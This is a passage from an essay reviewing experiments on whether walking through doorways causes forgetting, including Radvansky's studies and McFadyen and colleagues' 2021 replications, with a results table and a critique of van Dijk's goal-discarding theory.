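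In a follow-up with the same main title, *Walking through doorways causes forgetting*, Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin (2011) repeated the test with smaller screens and then in real rooms, and the effect appeared in both. Scientific American's *Doorway to Blame for Room Amnesia* compares walking across a room with walking the same distance through a doorway, so distance alone doesn't account for the forgetting. To test whether people forget because they remember things better in the place where they learned them, Radvansky and colleagues had participants pass through several doorways back to the first room. Their memory was no better there, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Walking through doorways causes forgetting new research shows* (2011).

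Later results are less consistent. McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021), in *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, estimated that the effect in comparable earlier studies was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and then ran four experiments. In the first two, people wore virtual-reality headsets and moved objects from table to table, either passing through a door on the way or staying in the same room. They then read a description such as "red cube" and said whether it matched the object they had just picked up or the one they had just put down. Some descriptions were false, combining the colour of one object with the shape of the other.

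All the rooms looked the same, whereas in the 2006 study the walls had different colours. People also couldn't tell whether they would go through a door until they had picked up the object. In the second experiment, they had to count backwards aloud as they moved.

| Answers of "yes" | After a doorway | In the same room |
|---|---|---|
| **No counting (29 people)** | | |
| Object picked up | 95.5% | 94.8% |
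| Object put down | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| False combination | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| **Counting backwards (45 people)** | | |
| Object picked up | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| Object put down | 82.3% | 81.9% |
| False combination | 37.9% | 30.1% |

The only reliable difference is in the last row. While counting, 33 of the 45 people made more errors on false combinations after a doorway, and nine made fewer. So they were more likely to mix up the objects, but they didn't forget them more often.

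The other two experiments used a real hallway, with or without curtains that divided it into three sections. Participants memorised the positions of 16 butterfly photographs. Then 26 of them watched a video of a walk along the hallway and back, and another 26 made the walk themselves. The video group placed about 36 per cent of the photographs correctly and the walking group about 40 per cent, so the task was neither too easy nor too hard. In both experiments, the curtains changed accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, although most participants believed the task was harder with curtains.

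These experiments don't overturn the earlier ones. People in the headsets were moved along automatically, and McFadyen and colleagues cite a finding that passive movement roughly halves the effect. Accuracy in the first experiment was so high that it left little room for forgetting, and a curtain may not feel like a doorway. *Visual event boundaries trigger forgetting despite active maintenance in visual working memory* reports that animated doorways did impair memory, especially for the first thing people saw in an event. The doorway animations were no more visually complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain the result. Doorways seem to disturb memory sometimes, depending on details nobody has identified.

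Even a perfectly reliable effect would be only loosely relevant to van Dijk's theory. His agent discards directions that no longer matter. The people in these experiments lost track of objects that they knew they might have to identify, which an efficient memory should have kept. Radvansky and Copeland found the larger effect for the object people were still carrying, which is especially awkward for the theory. The theory also doesn't predict a loss at every doorway, since the discarded goal information at D in the seven-state example is zero.

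A defender could reply that people clear their memory at doors out of habit. McFadyen and colleagues describe a common explanation of this kind: what someone has in mind in one room usually does little to predict what they will need in the next. This is close to van Dijk's reasoning, but it makes forgetting depend on a person's past experience with doorways, not on what they need now. An account in which memory follows the layout of the building would predict much the same forgetting.

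An experiment could distinguish these accounts by changing what people need to remember while keeping the building the same. Everyone would learn a colour that indicates which of two doors to take. One group would know they won't need the colour again, and the other would know they need it in the next room. If people discard goal information when it stops being useful, the first group should forget the colour much more often after the doorway. If the doorway causes the forgetting, both groups should forget it about equally often.
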